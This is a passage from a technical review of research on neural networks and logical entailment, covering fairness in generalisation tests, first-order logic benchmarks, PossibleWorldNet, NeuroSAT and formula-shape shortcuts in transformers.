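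Geiger and colleagues deliberately made the ordinary words easy. Two different nouns are always independent of each other, so a network only has to check whether the words in matching positions are the same. All the difficulty comes from the logical words. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". To label the pairs, they translated them into first-order logic and ran Prover9, with added premises stating that no term is empty or applies to everything. About 98% of pairs were neutral, so they sampled equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs.

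They trained five kinds of network on 500,000 pairs and tested them on 10,000 others from the same distribution. Three of the networks turn each sentence into a vector separately. One averages the word vectors, one runs an LSTM over the words, and one merges the words along a tree. The fourth is an LSTM with attention, which can use individual words of the premise while it processes the hypothesis. The fifth, an aligned tree network, first merges each word of the premise with its counterpart in the hypothesis, then combines the results up a single tree.

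| Network | All test pairs | Pairs that are neutral only because ordinary words differ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| LSTM | 95.6% | 26.9% |
| Tree | 96.0% | 31.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 95.8% | 35.7% |
| Aligned tree | 99.9% | 98.1% |

Three of the networks with high overall scores did very badly on the pairs in the last column. One such pair is "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" and "every wild baker sells some rock". Suppose a network encodes the quantifiers and the presence of an adjective, a noun, an adverb and a verb, but not which words they were. The second sentence then looks like the first with the adverb left out. Dropping an adverb here gives an entailment, so the network predicts "entailment". The correct label is neutral, because rubbing a rock doesn't imply selling one.

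This failure is hard to see in the overall scores because the pairs that test for it are rare. The LSTM got 73% of them wrong but made errors on only 4.4% of the whole test set, so these pairs make up at most about 6% of it. The averaging network's 82.3% is less impressive than it looks because every pair in that column is neutral, so a network that often answers "neutral" would score well.

Geiger and colleagues attribute the loss to the architecture. A network that encodes each sentence separately must preserve the identity of every word until the final comparison. The aligned network compares "baker" with "baker" immediately and then has to store only that they matched. Lack of room in the vectors doesn't explain the loss, because six words from lists of 100 carry about 40 bits of information, which 100 numbers can easily store, and doubling the length of the vectors changed almost nothing.

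### A lookup table as the standard of fairness

These results all came from a random split, so the test was fair. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) then asked, in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, how much a researcher could remove from the training data before the network could no longer be blamed for failing.

Their answer starts from a composition tree, which describes how to compute something in steps. It has three parts, written (T, Dom, Func). T is a tree with its branches in a fixed order. Dom gives each node the set of values that can occur there. Func gives each node *a* above the bottom row a function that takes the values of the nodes directly below it, c₁ to cₘ, and returns a value for *a*:

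Func(a): Dom(c₁) × … × Dom(cₘ) → Dom(a)

To use the tree, we put the input on the bottom row and apply the functions upwards until we reach the top.

The definition also needs a very simple learner, which receives the tree T and the correct value at every node for each training example. For each node, it stores a table that pairs every combination of child values seen in training with the resulting value. On a new example, it works up the tree by looking up each node's value in that node's table, and it gives no answer if an entry is missing. A training set is fair with respect to a function F if this learner learns F perfectly from it.

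Geiger and colleagues then state a property that guarantees fairness. It requires a composition tree with shape T that computes F, in which every function receives each of its possible inputs in at least one training example.

Their own illustration takes two steps. The first applies an operator to a truth value. The operator is either "not", which reverses the value, or "same", which leaves it alone. The second step applies the arrow of propositional logic, where "p → q" is false only if p is true and q is false. There are eight possible items, and these four make a fair training set:

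| Training item | First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T → same F | same F = F | T → F | F |
| T → not F | not F = T | T → T | T |
| F → not T | not T = F | F → F | T |
| F → same T | same T = T | F → T | T |

For the test item "T → not T", the third row gives the first step (not T = F), and the first row gives the second (T → F is false). The answer is therefore "false", though the whole item never occurred in training. The three remaining items can be solved the same way.

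The example also shows why the learner needs the intermediate values. If training gave only the final results, all four training items would also fit a rival rule in which the arrow has its correct meaning but "same" means "always F" and "not" means "always T". That rule wrongly gives "true" for "T → not T". Even a learner that assumes the correct tree could reasonably end up with it.

### Fair tests that standard networks fail

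Geiger and colleagues applied the definition to their language of two-quantifier sentences. They used the aligned tree, which combines the premise and the hypothesis word by word. A fair training set must show how each pair of quantifiers, such as "every" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis, acts on each relation that the phrases below them in the tree can have.

They made the task hard by giving the networks only the minimum training data that a fair test requires. The small example above does the same. In its training items, the left-hand value and the value after the operator always differ, so if one is T, the other is F. In all four test items, the two values are equal. A network that treats this coincidence as part of the rule will make errors on the test.

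The researchers trained the networks on the relations between matching phrases as well as whole sentences, so that the networks received the same information as the lookup table. For example, "happily kicks" entails "kicks". Each sentence pair gave 12 predictions. They also added an aligned network with the tensor term from Bowman's experiments. The lookup table solved the task perfectly, and a network that always chose one label would have scored about 33%.

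| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Aligned tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| Aligned tree with tensor | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The LSTM had scored 95.6% on the same language when the data was split randomly, without any help on the intermediate steps. Its fall to 52.5% is about the most direct measure we have of how much similar training examples had helped. When Geiger and colleagues gradually put more of the removed examples back, the aligned networks soon became perfect, while the standard ones improved only once the task was close to memorisation.

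It is less clear what the four low scores say about reasoning.

The lookup table is given the aligned tree, but an LSTM has to learn how the phrases fit together. Training on separate pairs of phrases supplies the missing labels but not the tree. For an LSTM, "fair" therefore means that the data would be enough for a different learner with the right decomposition already built in. Rules other than the intended one may still fit all of the LSTM's training data.

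This defence doesn't apply to the aligned networks. They had the tree and the intermediate labels, and the data filled in every table completely, yet they still got 10% to 20% of the test pairs wrong. One likely reason is that the lookup table passes only a label upwards, while a network passes a vector, which can carry traces of the particular words that produced it. An unfamiliar combination of traces may cause an error in a step that the network performs correctly elsewhere. All six networks also failed when the intermediate labels were withheld, but that version of the task is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' own definition.

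### Can a learner manage with less?

No test that is fair by this definition is impossible, since even a very simple lookup table passes it. Other tests may still be reasonable. The lookup table cannot chain facts together, so it fails on questions whose answers follow from the rest of the data. In Bowman's strictest test, for example, a network could still work out the relation between "most" and "no" by way of "some". Geiger and colleagues class this test as unfair, but Bowman's network labelled nearly all of those pairs correctly.

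Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) make a related criticism in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. Geiger and colleagues present their property as sufficient for fairness, but elsewhere call it a minimal requirement, which implies that no test without it could be fair. Moisio and colleagues accept that the property is sufficient but deny that it is necessary.

Much of the later argument concerns *COGS* (2020), a data set in which Kim and Linzen paired English sentences with logical formulas. Models must translate the sentences into formulas rather than draw inferences, but the same question of fairness arises. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". In *ReCOGS* (2023), Wu, Manning and Potts report that earlier models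 averaged roughly zero on this test. They suggest that the test may be unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because a learner could reasonably conclude that such phrases occur only as objects. They also trace part of the failure to incidental features of the formulas, such as variables numbered by word position.

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, tested how people handle a gap of this kind. They taught adults a verb-first language of eight invented words. In the training sentences, an adjective meaning "blue" described only objects. Participants then had to describe scenes in which the subject was blue. Of the 68 participants, 26 had learned the training sentences perfectly, and those 26 put the adjective on the subject in 88% of their answers.

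English speakers might have carried this over from English. In a second experiment, the adjective therefore meant that a shape cracked as a result of the collision. English can express such a result with an adjective for objects ("wiped the table clean") but not for subjects. The rate fell to 68%, still above the 50% that the researchers took as chance. Seven of the 55 successful learners never used the adjective on a subject, which fits the training data just as well.

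Kim and Smolensky conclude that the test is fair if we want networks to generalise as people do. An ambiguous training set is useful for this because it reveals the learner's bias. This position is sensible, but it means that a network can fail without making a logical mistake, by responding like the seven cautious learners instead of like most people. The adults had also used language all their lives, while the networks in these tests were usually trained from scratch.

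Moisio and colleagues tried to make up for some of that missing experience. They trained small transformers on variants of COGS with more kinds of noun phrase, but never put a phrase like "the cake on the plate" in subject position. Accuracy on that test rose as follows:

| Training data (each row keeps the additions above it) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with extra sentences to match the largest set | 1.7% |
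| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

By the 2019 definition, the test was as unfair in the last row as in the first. The variety apparently made it easier for the network to infer that anything that can be an object can also be a subject. However, results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the row for relative clauses. The invented phrases also have formulas of nearly the same shape as the target, so the last jump requires less of the network than the earlier ones.

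Built-in structure doesn't guarantee the same result. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system that uses the operations of a formal grammar to combine phrases. It scored 100% on all 18 COGS categories that put familiar words in new roles, and 0% on the subject test, which requires an operation that never occurred in training. For a learner of this kind, the 2019 definition separates fair tests from unfair ones roughly correctly.

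### Does the De Morgan test pass?

Geiger and colleagues say the training data lacked an entry that the lookup table needs to label "all hippos bark" and "no hippos not bark". That entry covers "all" paired with "no" when the verbs are exact negations of each other, and only the De Morgan pairs, which were absent from training, would have supplied it. The same objection applies to Bowman's two stricter tests but not to the mildest, so the network's failure on "some" and "no" in the mildest test still counts against it.

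The De Morgan test also fails the weaker requirement that the answer should follow from the rest of the data. A learner could take "all hippos bark" to mean that every hippo is bound to bark. On this reading, "all" still entails "some" and "most", excludes "no", and allows the same replacements of nouns and verbs, so every label in the training data remains correct. But the two hippo sentences are no longer equivalent, because every hippo might happen to bark without being bound to.

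This makes it reasonable for a network not to answer "equivalent", but it doesn't justify the plain tree network's failure in Repplinger's version, which accepted entailment in either direction. Even if "all hippos bark" means that hippos are bound to bark, it entails "no hippos don't bark", and the plain network still scored no better than chance.

A fair version of the test would have to include some De Morgan pairs in training. With only one quantifier in each sentence, those pairs would closely resemble the test pairs, and local generalisation would be enough to succeed, as it was for Bowman's 2013 network. Longer sentences allow a more demanding test, because a training set can cover every step and still omit most combinations of steps.

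## Do the zero-shot results on first-order logic hold up?

Mul and Zuidema trained networks on longer sentences than Bowman's and took the labels from first-order logic, which can derive De Morgan's laws. Their best type of network labelled 96% of new sentence pairs correctly. It also handled some sentence lengths and some words that were absent from its training data, and they concluded that memorising examples and interpolating between them could not explain this. *Recognizing Logical Entailment* (2018), Mul's master's thesis, supervised by Zuidema, describes the same experiments in more detail.

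### Nearly half of the old labels were different

Mul first ran one of the training sets for Bowman's 800-sentence language through a theorem prover, leaving out the sentences with "most". The prover disagreed with 45.3% of the original labels. For example, Bowman's program labelled "all turtles walk" and "all turtles not move" as independent, although they can't both be true. In each disagreement that Mul checked, the original label was wrong, probably because of the program rather than natural logic itself.

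The tree networks had scored above 99% on labels that often conflict with first-order logic, so they can't have learned the ordinary meanings of the quantifiers. They learned to reproduce the output of a labelling program, including its mistakes. They learned the corrected labels nearly as well, with the tensor network scoring 98.4% and the plain tree network 95.4%.

### A language with two quantifiers in each sentence

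The new language has the quantifiers "all" and "some", five nouns ("Romans", "Italians", "Germans", "Europeans" and "children") and four verbs ("love", "like", "hate" and "fear"). Every sentence has a subject and an object, each with its own quantifier, as in "all Europeans like some Italians". The word "not" can come before the first quantifier, the verb or either noun, so sentences have five to nine words.

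This is a small fragment of first-order logic. It has no "and", "or" or "if", and every inference has a single premise. Mul left out "most" because first-order logic cannot express it, and "two" and "three" partly because they slowed the prover down.

The grammar allows 6,400 sentences and therefore about 41 million ordered pairs. Mul and Zuidema trained on just under 30,000 pairs and tested on about 5,000, and no sentence appeared in both sets. The training pairs made up 0.07% of the possible pairs, compared with about 4% in Bowman's experiment.

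That percentage makes the test look harder than it was. If we ignore the nouns and verbs, a sentence has only 64 possible arrangements of quantifiers and "not", and a pair of sentences has 4,096. The training set had an average of about seven pairs for each of those 4,096. So most test pairs probably had a counterpart in training that differed only in its nouns or verbs, and local generalisation would be enough to get those right.

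### From formula to label

One of the published pairs is "all Europeans like some Italians" and "not some Italians not like some Europeans". The first step is to translate both sentences into formulas:

1. ∀x (European(x) → ∃y (Italian(y) ∧ like(x, y)))
2. ¬∃x (Italian(x) ∧ ¬∃y (European(y) ∧ like(x, y)))

The second formula means that no Italian likes no Europeans, so every Italian likes some European. If "not like some Europeans" instead meant that there is at least one European the person doesn't like, the published label would be wrong. The program also gives the prover the relevant facts about the words, in this case that all Italians are Europeans.

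Prover9 then searches for a proof that the first sentence entails the second. Every Italian is a European, so by the first sentence every Italian likes some Italian. The Italian they like is also a European, so every Italian likes some European, and the entailment holds.

The second sentence does not entail the first, so the label is forward entailment. In a world with one Italian and one German, where the Italian likes the German and the German likes nobody, the second sentence is true and the first is false. Mace4, the companion program, searches for small worlds of this kind. If neither sentence had entailed the other, the program would have checked whether both can be true together and whether both can be false together, which is enough to choose among the remaining labels.

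The paper's list of axioms doesn't include any statement that Germans or Romans exist. But according to the thesis, Mul added such statements for sentences with "all", and its sample proof contains them. So "all" probably entails "some" in these data, although the published list suggests otherwise.

### The twin network

Mul and Zuidema used a twin, or "Siamese", network, a recurrent network that reads both sentences with the same parameters. In the GRU version, the vector of 128 numbers after word t is

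hₜ = zₜ ⊗ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊗ h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the previous vector, h̃ₜ is a proposed replacement, and ⊗ multiplies matching positions. The gate zₜ contains numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and the previous vector. Where the gate is close to 1, the network keeps the old number almost unchanged, so a "not" at the start of a sentence can affect the vector at the end. A comparison layer then combines the two final vectors, as in Bowman's networks.

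| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 55.9% | 51.3% |
| Plain tree | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Tensor tree | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| Simple recurrent (no gates) | 97.9% | 87.3% |
| LSTM | 100% | 94.6% |
| GRU | 100% | 96.0% |

The summing network, which ignores word order, scored 93.9% on Bowman's quantifier task but only 51.3% here, so word order matters a great deal in this task. The GRU did slightly better than the tensor tree without being given any grammatical structure. The LSTM also beat the tensor tree, but by less than the LSTM's own scores varied between training runs. When Mul added brackets to show the recurrent networks how the words group together, the GRU's score barely changed and the LSTM's fell to 90.6%.

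### Sentences of a new length

In this language, the length of a sentence depends only on how many times it contains "not". The thesis reports two tests with unseen lengths:

| Words per sentence in training | Words per sentence in the test | Simple recurrent | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 | 8 or 9 | 47.9% | 51.9% | 54.5% |
| 5, 7 or 8 | 6 or 9 | 28.8% | 90.4% | 88.8% |

Both tests train the networks on 44 of the 64 arrangements of logical words and evaluate them on the other 20. Yet the GRU's scores on the two tests differ by almost 40 points.

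The 90.4% result is good evidence against the simplest kind of memorising, in which the network only stores a label for each pair of arrangements. Such a network would have no label stored for any of these test pairs, so the result is more than local generalisation in Veldhoen and Zuidema's sense.

It is weaker evidence against interpolation. A sentence with one "not" lies between sentences with none and sentences with two, and the network had trained on both. The language also has 1,600 six-word sentences and only 400 nine-word ones. If Mul drew the sentences at random, about 64% of the test pairs contained only six-word sentences. The GRU must then have scored at least 73% on the other pairs, so it extrapolated to some extent. But when every test sentence was longer than any in training, it got only about half of the pairs right, where always guessing the most common label would have scored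 25.8%.

Mul suggests that training on lengths 5, 6 and 7 encourages a network to treat these as the only possible lengths, while a gap in the sequence shows that others exist. This may be part of the explanation, but the network only has to label the longer sentences, not judge whether they are likely to occur. The training data for the failed test contained "not" in every possible position and every pair of positions. A network that had learned what "not" does in each position would have little trouble with a third "not".

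Even a good score on longer problems wouldn't show that a network understands the parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tests the recombination of known parts separately from the handling of longer sequences, and later work found that a network can have one of these abilities without the other. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki trained two language models, T5 and GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the premises needed to prove a conclusion. The premises formed chains such as "all a are b, all b are c", with invented words for a, b and c.

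On the longest chains, models that had never trained on such lengths scored 80% and 82%, about the same as models that had. On the shortest chains, models that had not trained on those lengths scored 84% and 76%, while models that had scored 99% and 98%. Some of GPT-4o-mini's errors were harmless extra premises, and accepting these would raise its score by about nine points. Still, short chains should be easier than long ones for a model that follows them one link at a time.

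### New words with ready-made vectors

A network can't use a word for which it has no vector. For the tests with new words, Mul and Zuidema therefore retrained the GRU with fixed vectors from GloVe, a method that computes them from how often words occur together in large collections of text. They took the best of five networks, which scored 97.1% on the ordinary test, replaced one word throughout the relevant test pairs, and supplied the new word's vector. Some replacements were synonyms, while others only had the same logical relations to the remaining words:

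| Original word | Accuracy | Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| children | 98.3% | kids | 91.9% |
| | | students | 94.6% |
| | | linguists | 86.3% |
| love | 97.0% | adore | 92.5% |
| fear | 97.2% | dread | 91.3% |
| hate | 97.4% | detest | 48.2% |
| Romans | 97.3% | Venetians | 97.3% |
| Germans | 96.8% | Polish | 96.3% |
| | | Dutch | 78.3% |
| | | Spanish | 62.9% |

Mul and Zuidema argue that the successes can't simply be due to similar vectors. By the usual measure, "detest" is slightly closer to "hate" than "adore" is to "love", but only "adore" worked. However, they compare each new word only with the word it replaces. The GRU was trained on four verbs, and its answer may depend on which of them the new vector most resembles. A network that interpolates would also fail on "detest" if the word's vector were closer to another verb's in the respects that the network uses.

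The design also can't show whether the network learned anything about the new word beyond which old word it resembles. A network that treats "Venetians" as another spelling of "Romans" would pass, because the two words never occur together. A harder test would put both in one pair. "All children like some Romans" entails "all children like some Italians" but not "all children like some Venetians", and a network that confused the two words would get the Venetians case wrong.

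### From Romans to rabbits

Mul and Zuidema next replaced several nouns at once, keeping the relations between them the same. With "Parisians", "French", "Polish", "Eurasians" and "students" in place of the five original nouns, the GRU still scored 86.7%. It did much worse when the new nouns came from a different subject:

| New nouns (for Europeans, Italians, Romans, Germans, children) | Accuracy |
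|---|---|
| mammals, rodents, rabbits, cats, pets | 59.0% |
| Christians, Protestants, Calvinists, Catholics, Orthodox | 56.3% |
| Americans, Ohioans, Clevelanders, Californians, women | 58.2% |

Mul and Zuidema describe these scores as far above chance for a task with seven labels, where random guessing would get about 14%. A better baseline is always guessing the most common label, which would get about 26% on a test set with a similar distribution, and the scores are well above that too. But the summing network got 51.3% on the original test without using word order. The GRU's 56% to 59% is only slightly higher, and much of that accuracy could come from the quantifiers, the negations and the four familiar verbs.

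Some of the new hierarchies are also questionable. Rabbits aren't rodents, for instance, and the test treats "Orthodox" as independent of both "Christian" and "Catholic", although Orthodox Christians are Christians and aren't Catholics. These problems probably don't explain the low scores, because the American nouns don't have them and scores on those nouns were no higher.

These tests are zero-shot only in a limited sense. The GRU had never trained on "Parisians", but the GloVe vector already contained information about how people use the word, and the network had to extract from it that Parisians are French. The 86.7% score shows that it could often do this for nouns similar to those in its training data. The lower scores may come from failing to find the relation between rabbits and mammals in the vectors rather than from failing to apply "all" or "not", but the test can't distinguish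 between these explanations.

### Invented words

There seems to be no published replication of these tests. In the closest follow-up, *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) used the same seven labels and trained networks on an artificial language with many more nouns and verbs. They then introduced new words with random vectors and tested pairs such as "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug". Exactly one of these sentences must be true whatever "blickets" and "wug" mean, so the logical words are enough to determine the correct label.

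The hardest of these pairs were the ones labelled negation, like the example:

| Network | Familiar words, all labels | Invented words, negation | The same after nine times as much training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, reading in both directions | 95.1% | 55.7% | 84.2% |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 96.0% | 90.7% | 85.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 93.1% | 23.7% | 80.0% |
| Convolutional network | 95.4% | 73.3% | 73.7% |

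The GRU did better on the other labels, scoring 88% or more. But its accuracy on negation varied greatly between sets of invented words, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the smaller training condition. If "all" and "don't" had fixed meanings for the network, the invented words around them shouldn't affect its accuracy. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that the meanings of logical words in these networks depend on the neighbouring words. More varied training reduced the problem for the GRU but didn't remove it. Mul and Zuidema's network was trained on only nine nouns and verbs in total, so there is little reason to assume that its handling of logical words would have transferred better to new vocabulary.

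### What the GRU kept track of

Mul also applied probing classifiers to the vectors of the best GRU trained without GloVe. One classifier predicted with 99.5% accuracy whether "not" came directly before the current word. When Mul plotted the vectors of sentences and their negations, the two groups lay on opposite sides of an almost straight line. The network had evidently kept information about a "not" in the first position until the end of the sentence.

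Another classifier had to predict whether each noun and verb was in an upward or a downward position. It reached only 62.5%, and Mul concluded that the network probably doesn't use anything like a calculus of monotonicity.

However, the labels for this classifier appear to be wrong. Mul assumed that a "not" before the verb reverses the direction only for the verb, but in the formulas behind the published entailment labels, it also reverses the direction for the object. For example, "all children not like all not Europeans" means that for every child there is some non-European whom the child doesn't like. This entails the same sentence with "Italians" in place of "Europeans", so the position of "Europeans" is downward. Mul labeled it upward, so the classifier's answer, "downward", counted as an error.

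The mistake could affect much of the data. Mul removed duplicate vectors. There are only 40 ways to begin a sentence up to its first noun but 6,400 up to its last, so most of the remaining vectors with a direction should belong to objects. About half of the sentences have a negated verb. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the GRU ignored monotonicity.

### Did learning transfer between quantifiers?

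None of the zero-shot tests removed a combination of quantifiers from training. Mul came closest by dividing the pairs into 16 groups, according to whether each sentence began with "all", "some", "not all" or "not some". GRUs trained and tested on a single group, with about 7,000 training pairs, averaged 91%. The GRU trained on all the groups together scored 96%, although it had only about 2,000 pairs from each group.

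Mul takes this as evidence of a rudimentary form of logical generalisation. The pairs from the other groups clearly helped, but they also contained the same nouns and verbs, with the same "not" before them. The network may have learned these words better from 30,000 pairs than from 7,000, without transferring anything from one quantifier to another. Checking this would require removing a group completely and testing the network on it. Langedijk and colleagues, including Zuidema, later held out patterns in this way, but with propositional operators instead of quantifiers.

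## Can a network combine propositional operators in new ways?

Propositional logic suits held-out pattern tests because it has few operators and no nouns or verbs whose meanings a network might fail to learn. But random formulas can also contain shortcuts. In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) designed their data to remove these shortcuts.

### Four formulas at a time

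Each item is a pair of formulas, A and B, and the network must decide whether A entails B. The obvious way to build such data is to generate random pairs and keep equal numbers with each answer. When Evans and colleagues tried this, they found that simple features of the formulas gave away the answer:

| Average over the pairs | A entails B | A does not entail B |
|---|---|---|
| A has "and" as its main operator | 35% | 20% |
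| B has "or" as its main operator | 34% | 16% |
| Assignments of true and false that make A true | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Variables in B that do not occur in A | 0.80 | 1.39 |

These differences come from the logic. An "and" formula is true in few situations, so it tends to entail many formulas, while an "or" formula is true in many situations, so many formulas entail it. A network could therefore do better than guessing by using only the main operators.

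To prevent this, Evans and colleagues chose formulas in groups of four, so that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. Here is one such group:

- p entails "p or q"
- "not p and not q" entails "not q"
- p does not entail "not q"
- "not p and not q" does not entail "p or q"

Each formula occurs once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", so neither A alone nor B alone predicts the label. Comparing the two can help a little, because B contained on average 1.25 variables that A lacked when A entailed B, and 1.60 when it didn't. A network that averages the symbols' vectors, and so ignores their order, scored 57.1% on the easiest test, where guessing would score 50%. Simple cues therefore seem to add only about seven points over guessing.

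The training set had 100,000 pairs, with up to ten variables and ten operators per formula. Of the five test sets, the "easy" set had formulas the same size as those in the training set, and the "hard" set had 15 to 20 operators per formula. The "big" set went up to 20 variables and 30 operators, and pairs in the "massive" set averaged about 18 variables and 49 operators. The "exam" set had 100 items based on logic textbooks. Evans and colleagues removed test formulas that differed from a training formula only in their variable letters.

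| Network | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of symbol vectors | 57.1% | 51.0% | 55.8% | 49.9% | 56.0% |
| Transformer | 56.8% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| Convolutional network | 59.7% | 52.6% | 54.9% | 50.4% | 54.0% |
| LSTM, formulas read together | 61.8% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 50.6% | 61.0% |
| LSTM, formulas read separately | 68.3% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 52.7% | 70.0% |
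| Plain tree | 72.2% | 69.7% | 67.9% | 56.6% | 85.0% |
| Tree with LSTM gates | 77.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 59.3% | 75.0% |
| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 73.4% | 96.0% |

The tree networks did better than the LSTMs, probably because they received the structure of each formula. They still needed help to learn that variable letters are arbitrary. When Evans and colleagues randomly shuffled the letters during training, the tree networks improved by 7 to 15 points.

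### A network with the definition of entailment built in

Evans and colleagues' own network, PossibleWorldNet, did far better than the rest. Its design follows the definition of entailment. With 1 for true and 0 for false, A entails B when A's value is less than or equal to B's in every possible situation. For example, "p or q" does not entail p, because when p is false and q is true, "p or q" is 1 and p is 0.

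We can turn this into a product. Each situation contributes a 1 if it passes the comparison and a 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the whole product 0. PossibleWorldNet replaces each part of this calculation with something that training can adjust:

P(A entails B) = f(s(w₁, A), s(w₁, B)) × … × f(s(wₙ, A), s(wₙ, B))

Here each "world" w is a vector of random numbers. The function s is a tree network that computes a vector for a formula in a given world. The network learns a separate way to process the world's random numbers for each variable, so the same variable p can have different vectors in different worlds. The function f replaces the strict "less than or equal to" with a comparison of the two formulas' vectors that returns a number between 0 and 1.

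The network has to learn what "and", "or", "not" and "if" do, since nothing in the formula distinguishes them. It doesn't have to learn that entailment means checking every situation, or that a single counterexample refutes it, because the design already includes both rules. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the network to perform best, given how much is built into its design.

PossibleWorldNet's scores also resemble those of a simple sampling procedure. Evans and colleagues estimated that checking 256 random rows of the truth table would find a counterexample 97.2% of the time on the hard set. PossibleWorldNet, with at most 256 worlds, scored 96.7%. Pairs in the hard set have only 184 rows on average, so 256 samples can cover much of the table. Pairs in the massive set average about 850,000 rows, and the network's score fell to 73.4% on that set.

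Later networks without built-in worlds did better than PossibleWorldNet on the massive set. The network in Chvalovský's *Top-Down Neural Model for Formulae* (2019) passed information down the tree from the main operator to the variables and scored 83.6%. The network in Rawson and Reger's *Directed Graph Networks for Logical Entailment* (2020) passed it in both directions and scored 89.2%. On the hard set, they scored 83.2% and 91.2%, both lower than PossibleWorldNet. The built-in worlds seem to have helped most where a few hundred samples cover most of the truth table.

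These designs have assumptions of their own. Both ignore variable names and track only which variables are the same, so neither has to learn that the names are arbitrary. Rawson and Reger also rewrote every "if A then B" as "not A or B", which left their network with one fewer operator to learn.

### NeuroSAT and the symmetry of "not"

A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of true and false makes it true. Entailment reduces to satisfiability, because A entails B exactly when "A and not B" is unsatisfiable. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to classify formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They built the formulas in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differ in a single "not", so crude statistics could not separate them.

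NeuroSAT classified 85% of problems with 40 variables correctly. Selsam and colleagues could also read a satisfying assignment from its activations for 70% of the satisfiable problems, although the training data labeled each problem only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The network output "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it found a solution, then "satisfiable" with high confidence. It could also solve some problems with 200 variables if it ran for longer. These results are good evidence that NeuroSAT had learned to search for solutions.

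When trained on different data, the same design learned something much less general. Selsam and colleagues made a version of the data in which every unsatisfiable problem contained one of three small contradictions. The retrained network scored 100%, higher than the original network, but apparently by recognising those contradictions. The researchers saw no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove a formula unsatisfiable.

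NeuroSAT provides little evidence about combining operators, because all its problems have the same form. Each is a list of clauses, such as "p or not q", joined by "and", and "not" applies only to single variables. The design also links each variable directly to its negation and treats the two alike. The network therefore never had to learn what "not" does to a compound formula.

### Producing an assignment instead of a label

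In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (2020), Hahn, Kreber and colleagues gave a transformer much less help. They trained it to read a propositional formula and write an assignment that makes the formula true. For "not a and (b or c)", one correct answer is the partial assignment "a false, b true", which leaves out c because c's value then makes no difference.

The dataset contained a million random formulas with up to five variables and the operators "not", "and", "or", "if and only if" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one side is true. For each formula, a conventional solver supplied one answer, meaning truth values that make the formula true. The transformer matched the solver's answer 58.1% of the time, but 96.5% of its answers were correct. For "b or not (a and d)", for example, the solver made a false and the transformer made d false, and either makes the formula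 true.

Hahn and colleagues took the gap between the two scores as a sign that the transformer had learned the meaning of the formulas and wasn't just imitating the solver. The gap does rule out pure imitation, but Langedijk and colleagues found that many of the formulas are easy to satisfy. On average, half of all complete assignments and 29% of partial ones make a formula true. With five variables there are only 242 possible answers, so a network could also improve its score a lot by learning which answers tend to work.

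### Formulas that lean to the right

More seriously, Langedijk and colleagues found that the part of a formula to the right of an operator was, on average, about twice as long as the part to the left (5.5 symbols against 2.7). To see whether this mattered, they swapped the two sides of every operator. All the two-part operators in the data are symmetric ("a and b" means the same as "b and a"), so each mirrored formula has the same solutions as the original.

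A transformer also needs information about each symbol's position, because it processes all the symbols together. Langedijk and colleagues tried supplying this by either numbering the symbols from left to right or describing each symbol's place in the formula's tree.

| Training data and positions | Original formulas | Mirrored formulas | Balanced formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, numbered positions | 94.5% | 56.6% | 71.2% |
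| Original, tree positions | 93.7% | 68.5% | 81.2% |
| Balanced, numbered positions | 94.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

Mirroring the formulas lowered the scores of the transformers trained on the original data by 25 to 38 points. These transformers evidently relied on the formulas' usual shape. Testing on a random split could not have revealed this, because its test formulas are skewed toward the same shape. Langedijk and colleagues fixed the problem by flipping half of the subformulas at random, and used the balanced data from then on.

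On ordinary test formulas from the balanced data, the transformer scored 94% with numbered positions and 91% with tree positions. Langedijk and colleagues also replaced the part of the transformer that reads the formula. The model scored 90% with an LSTM in that role and 87% with a graph network, which receives the formula's tree as a set of connected nodes.

### Seven gaps in the training data

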